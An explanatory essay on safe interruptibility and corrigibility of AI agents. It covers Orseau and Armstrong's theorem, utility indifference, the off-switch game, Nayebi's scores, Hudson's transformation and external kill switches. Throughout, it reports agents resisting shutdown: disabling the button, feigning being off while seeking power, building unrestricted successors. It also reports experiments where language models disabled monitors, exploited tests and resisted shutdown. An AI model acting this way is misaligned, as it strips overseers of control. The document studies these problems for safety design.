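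Overriding AIXI's actions can remove either dogma, because one positive reward after a forced departure from the policy rules out the punishing environment. AIXI would then stop believing that it must disable the button. But the obedient AIXI would also lose the belief that made it obey if its operators overrode one of its ordinary actions while the light was off and the robot then earned a reward.

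## How can a universal agent that explores be made safely interruptible?

AIXI fails Orseau and Armstrong's test because it stops exploring, so they look for a safely interruptible universal agent among those that never stop. They start from Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which acts on the first environment in a numbered list that fits its whole history and sometimes explores in bursts of about log t random actions. Orseau and Armstrong change this agent in two ways. Their Theorem 18 shows that the new agent is weakly safely interruptible in the class of all deterministic computable environments if

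θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1)

where θ is the probability that the agent obeys a pressed button at step t. The definition would allow a different θ for each trigger and interruption policy, but this one schedule works for all of them. The designers therefore don't need to know in advance when operators will interrupt or what they will make the agent do.

### The two changes

The original agent starts a burst at step t with probability 1/t. The new one does so with probability √(t+1) − √t, which is about 1/(2√t). Most of the square roots cancel in the sum of these probabilities, so the new agent starts √(t+1) − 1 bursts on average in the first t steps. In the first million steps, that is about 1,000 bursts, compared with about 14 for the original agent.

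The new agent also picks its model, the environment it bases its actions on, only when a burst ends, and it follows the best policy for that model until the next burst. It does so even if a percept contradicts the model. Around step 1,000,000, it could follow a contradicted model for about 2,000 steps. This can happen only finitely often, so it makes no difference in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong kept the model fixed between bursts to simplify one step of the proof, and they expect the theorem to hold without this rule.

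### Why the bursts have to be more frequent

Exposing a mistake in a model can take several actions in a row, and an interruption at any of them spoils the attempt. Suppose it takes five actions and the operators press the button at every step. The agent escapes each interruption with probability 1/log t, so it gets through five steps with probability 1/(log t)^5. If bursts start with probability 1/t, the chance that one starts at step t and gets that far is

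1/(t · (log t)^5)

The sum of these chances over all steps is finite. With natural logarithms, bursts become five steps long at about step 148, and the expected number of such bursts from then on is only 0.0004, so the agent would probably never correct the mistake.

One remedy is to let the agent escape more often. With θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), the factor (log t)^5 becomes (log(log t))^5, and the sum grows without limit. Orseau and Armstrong mention this schedule without a proof and call it "unsatisfyingly slow". Their own remedy is to make the agent explore more. If bursts start with probability 1/(2√t), the chance becomes 1/(2√t · (log t)^5). This sum also grows without limit, and would even if the agent needed 500 free steps in a row instead of five, because √t eventually outgrows any fixed power of log t.

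| | Bursts with probability 1/t | Bursts with probability √(t+1) − √t |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent exploring in the first million | About 100 | About 12,000 |
| θ | 1 − 1/log(log t) | 1 − 1/log(t + 1) |
| Pressed buttons ignored at step 1,000,000 | 38 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Pressed buttons ignored at step 10^12 | 30 per cent | 4 per cent |

Even under the better schedule, the share of ignored interruptions falls to 1 per cent only at about step 10^43. The agent also decides at random, separately at each step, whether to obey, so if an operator holds the button down for ten steps around step 1,000,000, it has only a 47 per cent chance of obeying throughout.

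### The proof

The proof splits the gap in value between the agent and the best possible policy into two losses. One comes from exploring instead of following the best policy for the agent's model, and the other arises if that policy is not the best one for the true environment. Both losses must average out to zero along the history that the interrupted agent produces.

The agent settles permanently on some model, as in Lattimore and Hutter's proof. Interruptions don't prevent this, because an interruption replaces the agent's action but the percept that follows still comes from the true environment, so it cannot count against that environment.

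The average loss from exploring approaches zero because bursts of exploration become rare. For γ = 0.99, a burst lowers the agent's value by more than 0.01 only while it lasts and during the 459 steps before it. A thousand bursts of about 14 steps each can affect nearly half of the first million steps in this way, but the million bursts in the first 10^12 steps affect at most 0.05 per cent of those steps. Future interruptions don't affect this result, because the test measures how well the base policy would do if interruptions had ended.

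That leaves the loss from a wrong model. Suppose it does not average out to zero. Then there is some ε such that, on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero, the settled model's policy is worse than the best policy by more than ε. At each of these steps, some short sequence of actions would contradict the model:

- If the model overrates its own policy by more than ε/2, following that policy soon produces a percept that the model did not predict.
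- Otherwise, the model values its own policy at more than ε/2 below what the best policy would really earn. The model rates no policy above its own, so it underrates the best policy by more than ε/2. Following the best policy then contradicts the model.

The contradiction arises within a fixed number of steps, because two reward streams that agree for long enough differ in value by at most ε/2.

Lattimore and Hutter overlooked the case in which the model overestimates the value of its own policy, and Orseau and Armstrong correct this. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the left lever gives 0.5, but predicts that the right lever gives 1 when it gives 0. Pulling the left lever is best, and it never reveals the error. An uninterrupted agent would soon pull the right lever and discover the error, but operators can keep stopping it from doing so.

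It remains to show that the agent will carry out one of these revealing sequences. If there are two actions and the sequence has n steps, random actions match it with probability 1/2^n. The chance that a burst starts at step t, escapes interruption for n steps and matches the sequence is at least about

1/(2√t · (2·log t)^n)

The sum of these chances grows without limit, even if we count only the steps at which the model's policy is worse by more than ε. The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, then implies that the event happens infinitely often with probability 1. But a single occurrence would have made the agent reject the model we assumed it had settled on. So there is no such ε, and the average loss tends to zero.

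### How long exposing a mistake can take

For an agent with γ = 0.5, five steps are enough to expose any error that reduces value by more than a sixteenth of the maximum. If operators press the button at every step, the chance of five uninterrupted steps in a row around step 1,000,000 is about 2 in a million. A burst of exploration also has to start at the right moment, and its actions have to match the sequence that exposes the error. The chance of all this happening together is about 3 in 100 billion per step. The expected number of successes reaches 1 only at about step 10^19.

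A more patient agent needs longer sequences. With γ = 0.99, exposing an error that loses the agent 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 can take 528 steps, and the expected number of successes reaches 1 at about step 10^4,560.

These are worst cases, and an agent that people interrupt only occasionally would usually learn much faster. El Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that their schedules for several agents converge very slowly. They chose these schedules to cope with an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

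### Could θ rise faster?

Orseau and Armstrong leave this question open. Their proof gives a partial answer, though they don't draw it themselves. It requires only that any fixed power of 1 − θ eventually stays above 1/t^(1/4). The schedule

θ = 1 − e^(−√(log t))

also meets this condition. With it, the agent ignores 2.4 per cent of pressed buttons at step 1,000,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 10^12. The cost is slower learning under constant interruption, because the chance of five uninterrupted steps around step 1,000,000 drops from 2 in a million to about 8 in a billion.

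The proof does not work if 1 − θ falls as 1/√t. The chance that a burst starts and gets through just two steps would then be 1/(2t√t), and the sum of these chances is finite. Q-learning can use a similar schedule, based on the number of visits to each state, because it learns from single steps and keeps returning to the same states. A universal agent may need a long run of free actions, and it may never return to the same situation.

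### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only deterministic environments. Lattimore and Hutter chose this class for simplicity and because it was already difficult enough to be interesting. The agent needs this restriction because it rejects an environment after a single wrong prediction. If the weather at the warehouse were truly random, then with probability 1 no program would print the endless sequence of wet and dry days, and the agent would eventually reject every model on its list. It would never settle on one, so the proof would fail at its first step.

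The agent is also uncomputable, like AIXI. No deterministic program can be weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, so none can be weakly safely interruptible in it either.

There is also no rate of convergence. The agent changes its model only finitely many times, but an environment with a 20-bit program may have more than a million other environments ahead of it on the list. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic" and points out that they do not extend to arbitrary deployed agents.

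Finally, the agent meets only the weak standard. Each burst of exploration commits it to about log t random actions. Once bursts are longer than its horizon, its value at the start of each one is roughly that of acting at random, so the gap between its value and the optimal value keeps returning. Orseau and Armstrong conclude that the agent "will not try to prevent" operators from interrupting it. This is true of its plans in that they take no account of future overrides, but its random actions may include the ones that cut the button's cable.

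### Later universal agents

Nobody appears to have extended Theorem 18 to environments that involve chance, or to have proved a similar theorem for BayesExp or Thompson sampling. Leike covers both agents in such environments, but without interruptions.

BayesExp looks like the easier case, because the limit on how much it can learn also limits how many exploration phases it needs. If operators press the button at every step, a phase of H steps finishes without interruption with probability of about 1/(log t)^H, so the agent may need about (log t)^H times as many phases. With a constant horizon, exploration would still take up a vanishing share of its time. This is only a sketch of an argument.

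Thompson sampling may not be weakly asymptotically optimal even without interruptions. Cohen and colleagues say that it is, but Leike's theorem establishes only that it is asymptotically optimal in mean. Constant interruption would also cut short more and more of the policies the agent samples, so it would see less and less of what they achieve.

AIQI, the model-free agent, explores enough and can handle chance, but it would probably fail for the same reason as Sarsa. Kim and Lee explain that if another policy produces the history, AIQI eventually chooses the actions with the highest value under that policy instead of under its own. They do not discuss interruption, but an interrupted agent's history comes partly from the interruption policy. If AIQI's predictors learn the values of its interrupted behaviour, it will avoid s2 in Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example. Exploration is therefore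 necessary but not sufficient for a universal agent to be safely interruptible.

The closest later relative is an agent that Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, designed for environments with chance. It is a variant of AIXI that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that rewards could fall to a large negative number, −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A trusted mentor takes over in two circumstances:

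- The agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.
- A random draw, which succeeds with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, starts a period of about log t/(6(1 − γ)) steps under a mentor.

The second rule replaces the random bursts of exploration in Orseau and Armstrong's agent. Because mentors do the exploring, nobody has to make their control fail on purpose, so θ need not be below 1.

Unlike Theorem 18, this result includes a rate. Over the first T steps, the expected number on which the agent does clearly worse than the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). But the constants can be very large. For γ = 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time around step 1,000,000, and about 4 per cent around step 10^12. The result also compares the agent with its mentors rather than with the best possible policy, and it does not cover operators who interrupt whenever they like.

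Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with designs in which an agent plans as if its stop button did nothing. If such an agent learns that its operators would scrap an agent that didn't stop, it may pretend to be off whenever they press the button, and then seek power so that it no longer has to pretend. They expect their own agent to be more robust because its estimates can trigger the handover to a mentor. They acknowledge that it might still build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

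## What do these results tell a designer of interruptible agents?

Theorem 18 describes an agent that people can keep interrupting without spoiling what it learns. But this agent has to keep trying random actions forever, and it sometimes ignores the button. An operator usually wants a cautious agent and a button that works the first time. People press the button when they think the agent is about to do harm, but the proof requires the agent to escape some of those interruptions and experiment anyway. The button is also least reliable at the beginning, when the agent knows least. At step 10, the agent ignores 42 per cent of presses.

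### What a perfect button does to Q-learning

Setting θ to 1, so that interruptions always succeed, can do more than slow learning. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, it can lead Q-learning to avoid the button, even though Q-learning passes the test for safe interruptibility. In s1, the agent can stay for 0.9 per step (action b) or earn 1 and move to s2 (action a), where operators force it to take b for no reward. If they do this on every visit, the agent never takes a in s2, so its estimate for that action stays at whatever value the programmer first entered. If that value is 0, a common choice, and γ = 0.5, Q-learning values a in s1 at no more than 1.45 and b at 1.8, so it stays in s1.

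An initial estimate above 1.6 would prevent this, because the agent would go on expecting a reward that nobody lets it collect. The same optimism would make it return repeatedly to places where a is actually harmful. If designers have a simulator they trust, they could instead let the agent learn about s2 there, where nobody needs to interrupt it.

Another way out is to set θ to exactly 1 for the first billion steps and switch to the schedule of Theorem 18 afterwards. The proof still works, since a sum that grows without limit still does so without its first billion terms. But the proof also works if θ is 0 for those steps. This is a weakness in the definition, which only requires θ to approach 1 in the limit and so allows a button that works perfectly or does nothing throughout the agent's working life.

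### Is safe interruptibility the right target?

The definition measures lost reward, and an agent can resist its operators without losing any. Suppose the warehouse robot passes the stop button on its way to work and can disable it without wasting a step. By this test, a policy that disables the button every morning is as good as one that leaves it alone. If disabling the button loses the robot one step of reward, the weak standard still allows it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is 20 times in the first million steps. If the button stays broken, disabling it once may be enough to prevent later interruptions.

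The definition also fits permanent shutdown badly. Orseau and Armstrong have in mind agents that people interrupt and then allow to continue. Operators might take over a robot to stop it misbehaving, to get it out of a delicate situation, or to use it for a task it never learned. If they instead wanted to end its activity and hold it still from step 1,000,000 to step 2,000,000, the schedule in Theorem 18 would still let it act for itself on about 70,000 of those steps. They could cut the power, but that is an event in the agent's environment, and the definition does not cover such events.

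Orseau and Armstrong leave open the problem of planned interruptions, which they think may need "a completely different solution". If people stop the robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., it should accept this and also, at 1:59, put down the box it is carrying. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to put down the box.

According to the online encyclopedia Arbital, a broader problem is that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not help if the agent foresees its first one. Foreseeing an override would not change AIXI's plans, because AIXI plans as if it will always choose its own actions. But an agent that predicts its own behaviour, or that expects someone to cut the power, can act before anyone has touched the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) likewise notes that the approach works only if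 the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Keeping the switch secret would not help much, because an agent that has read about such designs could suspect a hidden switch and take precautions against every kind it can imagine.

Arbital adds that an advanced agent that knew about the code making it interruptible would have no reason to want to keep it or to copy it into a successor. *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Armstrong and others that introduced the term, asked for much more than safe interruptibility. According to Thorstad's list of its conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Safe interruptibility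 covers part of the first condition.

As a designer, I would worry most about Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that the reward function is correct, because a wrong reward function is one of the main reasons to press the button. Suppose the robot gets more reward for working faster, and its designers forgot to penalise knocking over shelves. Operators stop it a hundred times on its way into the same shelf. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from these interruptions, and its base policy still heads for the shelf. The definition of safe interruptibility requires this, because the fast route gets the most reward. Replacing single actions also doesn't address two other reasons Hudson gives for changing an agent's goal: the agent may have learned the wrong lesson from a correct goal, or people may want something new.

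Much of this criticism concerns a problem that Orseau and Armstrong mostly did not set out to solve. Engineers might train a Mars rover on Earth and carry it back whenever it leaves the test area. Nobody will carry it back on Mars, so it should learn nothing from these interruptions. The engineers know what reward they want, they control the rover anyway, and a bias that fades with training is good enough for them. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility, which is a fair description. But Orseau and Armstrong also offer their universal agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, and removing a learned bias is not enough to answer that worry.

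### Paying the agent for the interruption

Before his work with Orseau, Armstrong had proposed compensating an agent for whatever an interruption would cost it. Soares and colleagues applied this idea, known as utility indifference, to agents that expect people to change their utility function, the rule by which they score outcomes. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal utility N. If someone does, it receives a shutdown utility S plus a correction:

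E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

The agent then gets as much on average whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by preventing a press. This works from the first step and needs no exploration, provided the agent can calculate the expected value in both cases.

However, the agent's total expected utility is now E[N | not pressed], so it benefits if the cases without a press are the good ones. Suppose good and bad days are equally likely, and a day's work is worth 1 on a good day and 0.2 on a bad day. If people press the button at random, the agent expects 0.6. If it can rig an alarm so that they press on every bad day and on no good day, it expects 1, although no day has become better. The agent thus has a reason to cause its own shutdown half the time. Researchers call this "managing the news".

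Holtman, who has designed corrigible agents, stresses that Soares and colleagues showed that their own design had this flaw. He considers their list of criteria the paper's main contribution. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button.

### Making the agent unsure what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In this game, an agent tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what that utility is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

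Suppose the agent thinks its action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6. If the human knows which case is true and stops only the bad action, waiting has an expected value of 0.8. The agent therefore prefers to let the human decide, because the human's choice reveals whether the action is good.

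If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.8 − p, so the agent acts without asking if p is above 0.2. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that its action is good, it waits only if the human errs less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore stop deferring to the human as it learns. Safe interruptibility, by contrast, gives no guarantee about the agent's early behaviour, only about its behaviour in the limit.

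Hudson points out that the argument requires an agent that already tries to maximise human utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and that the argument can fail if the players have only partial information. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an odd case of the second problem, in which giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait, because waiting itself conveys information.

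*The Veto Variable* describes an agent without this uncertainty. The agent regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override. Even if its goal is human welfare, it has a reason to make overrides less likely. It can do this without harming anyone, by influencing the people in charge or making itself indispensable.

### Separating obedience from the task

Nayebi argues that a single reward cannot make an agent corrigible in general. His impossibility result concerns agents that maximise one stream of discounted reward in environments with three features:

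- Switching off gives a reward of 0 forever.
- Some action permanently replaces all rewards with a number more than twice as large as any genuine one.
- Some catastrophes earn a positive reward by mistake.

Such an agent avoids shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it has an incentive to tamper with its reward. No single reward function meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across this class. That result depends heavily on these features, and the theorem does not apply to a designer who can prevent tampering and penalise the catastrophes.

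Nayebi's remedy gives the agent five scores. From most to least weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety violation. If task values lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible step is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet his conditions. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which loses 68 points. The scores for truth, reversibility and the task can together offset at most 67 of those points.

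The weighted total is still a single number, so the protection comes from what the scores reward and how he weights them. His theorems also assume that the agent keeps maximising this total. The remedy therefore does not solve the problem for an agent that can overwrite its reward, which is the setting where he proves it unsolvable.

For a single round, he proves that the agent always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth. Because it always waits, a person has to approve everything it does. His theorem for many rounds allows for small errors in the learned scores, but it covers only very short-sighted agents. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. One margin is at most the fourth weight, and his other conditions make the sum more than 4.5 times that weight. These requirements can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, for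 any choice of weights. The next two rewards then carry at least 99 per cent of the total discount weight, and an agent that looks no further ahead has little reason to resist shutdown.

Nayebi handles successors by making every new agent inherit the five scores. No program can decide in general whether a tampered agent will ever misbehave, but he shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

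### Letting the agent refuse, then rewarding it for accepting

An agent that can refuse a shutdown request without penalty has no reason to spend effort on preventing one. Hudson's corrigibility transformation therefore gives the agent such a way to refuse. The agent's reward for any choice is the value it would expect if it refused and kept pursuing its original goal, plus a small bonus for accepting. It receives this reward before the choice takes effect and cares about nothing that happens afterward.

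Suppose a direct route to a goal is worth 40 points, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal lowers this to 36. On the direct route, a shutdown request arrives half the time, and an agent that obeys it ends up with −100 points instead of 40. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 40 | 40 |
| Direct route, accept | −30 | 41 |
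| Detour, refuse | 36 | 36 |
| Detour, accept | 36 | 37 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformation removes the incentive to avoid updates sent through approved channels, for any goal that does not depend on which goals the agent has. The transformed agent also performs as well as the original until the first request arrives, if the effects of an action do not depend on which goal the agent has. But the agent can be relied on to keep the channel intact only if breaking it would leave the agent worse off. Like AIXI, it would still sell the button's cable for a small extra reward. An extension covers successors, but it requires designers to know which actions create agents that resist correction.

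The agent must also learn what would happen if it refused. Hudson suggests that during training, a decision to accept should take effect only with some probability, which makes the button unreliable again, but only at that stage.

In one experiment, three language models attempted coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor shut a model down if it detected a plan to exploit them. When told in the prompt that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73 per cent of runs. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it in 1 per cent. They still exploited the tests in 92 per cent of runs with that goal, so accepting correction did not make them behave well. The experiment changed only the prompt and did not train any model on the new goal.

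| Design | Main assumptions | Does the agent have a reason to keep the button working? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent can calculate the compensation and cannot influence when people press | No |
| Off-switch game | The agent wants what the human wants, is unsure what that is, and trusts the human's judgement | Yes, while it is unsure |
| Nayebi's five scores | The scores are accurate, and a person approves every action | Yes, the second score rewards it |
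| Corrigibility transformation | The agent predicts the results of refusing correctly | Only if breaking it costs reward |

### How much should designers require?

Thorstad thinks the requirements in much of this literature are too strict. For arguments about existential risk, he says, it is enough that agents accept shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the usual requirement that agents not cause their own shutdown, since their doing so might be welcome in such a case.

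His main argument is that an agent's preferences can differ before and after a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences should become more willing to stop. He and *The Veto Variable* disagree on this point, because an agent with a settled goal does not treat the request as a correction.

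Thorstad also warns of a "safety tax", performance that designers give up for safety. He discusses a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that makes agents indifferent to how long they run. If a run lasts two steps and pressing a button adds three more, such an agent chooses each length half the time, no matter how much it could achieve in five steps. Orseau and Armstrong's requirement is demanding too, since it must hold for every trigger and every interruption policy, even foolish ones. Meeting it also reduces safety, because some button presses are ignored and the agent never stops exploring.

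The evidence on current systems is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a separate test of three models, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. Hudson's figures fit this pattern, since the models readily disabled the monitor under one prompt and almost never under another. These results support the view that clear instructions matter a great deal, but they are weak support for relying on instructions when the stakes are catastrophic, and none of the tests involved a catastrophe.

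Limiting the requirement to catastrophes is hard in practice, because operators often press the button without knowing what will happen next. A designer can hardly build a button that works only when a catastrophe would otherwise have followed.

### Stopping the agent from outside

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends controls that do not depend on the agent's goals. Developers should build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system it runs on. Operators should be able to slow, pause, isolate or terminate the agent, and to redirect it without abandoning the whole task. Whoever controls the environment it runs in should also reverse its effects when necessary. Singapore's technology regulator similarly advises that kill switches for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, should run on a separate control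 layer that the agent cannot tamper with.

A mechanism like this can work the first time and can stop an agent permanently. It doesn't require exploration, a correct reward function or a long wait before a guarantee applies.

An external stop does not solve the problem that Orseau and Armstrong started with. If the agent keeps learning, the stop is an event in its environment that cuts off its reward, as it was for the warehouse robot. Developers still have to decide how such events enter the training data. Because the stop always works, the data will not include what the agent would have achieved without it. This is how Q-learning came to avoid s2. An agent that has stopped learning avoids this problem, but the problem returns if someone trains a successor on its records.

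Whether the agent can tamper with the mechanism depends on computer security, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable agent may try to get around it. Someone also has to notice when to use the mechanism. Users who see too many requests for approval start to accept them without reading, which is a problem for Nayebi's design as well. The recommendations cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and explicitly exclude agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. They also leave to future work how to retire an agent, including how to terminate the sub-agents and background tasks it has started and how to revoke its credentials.
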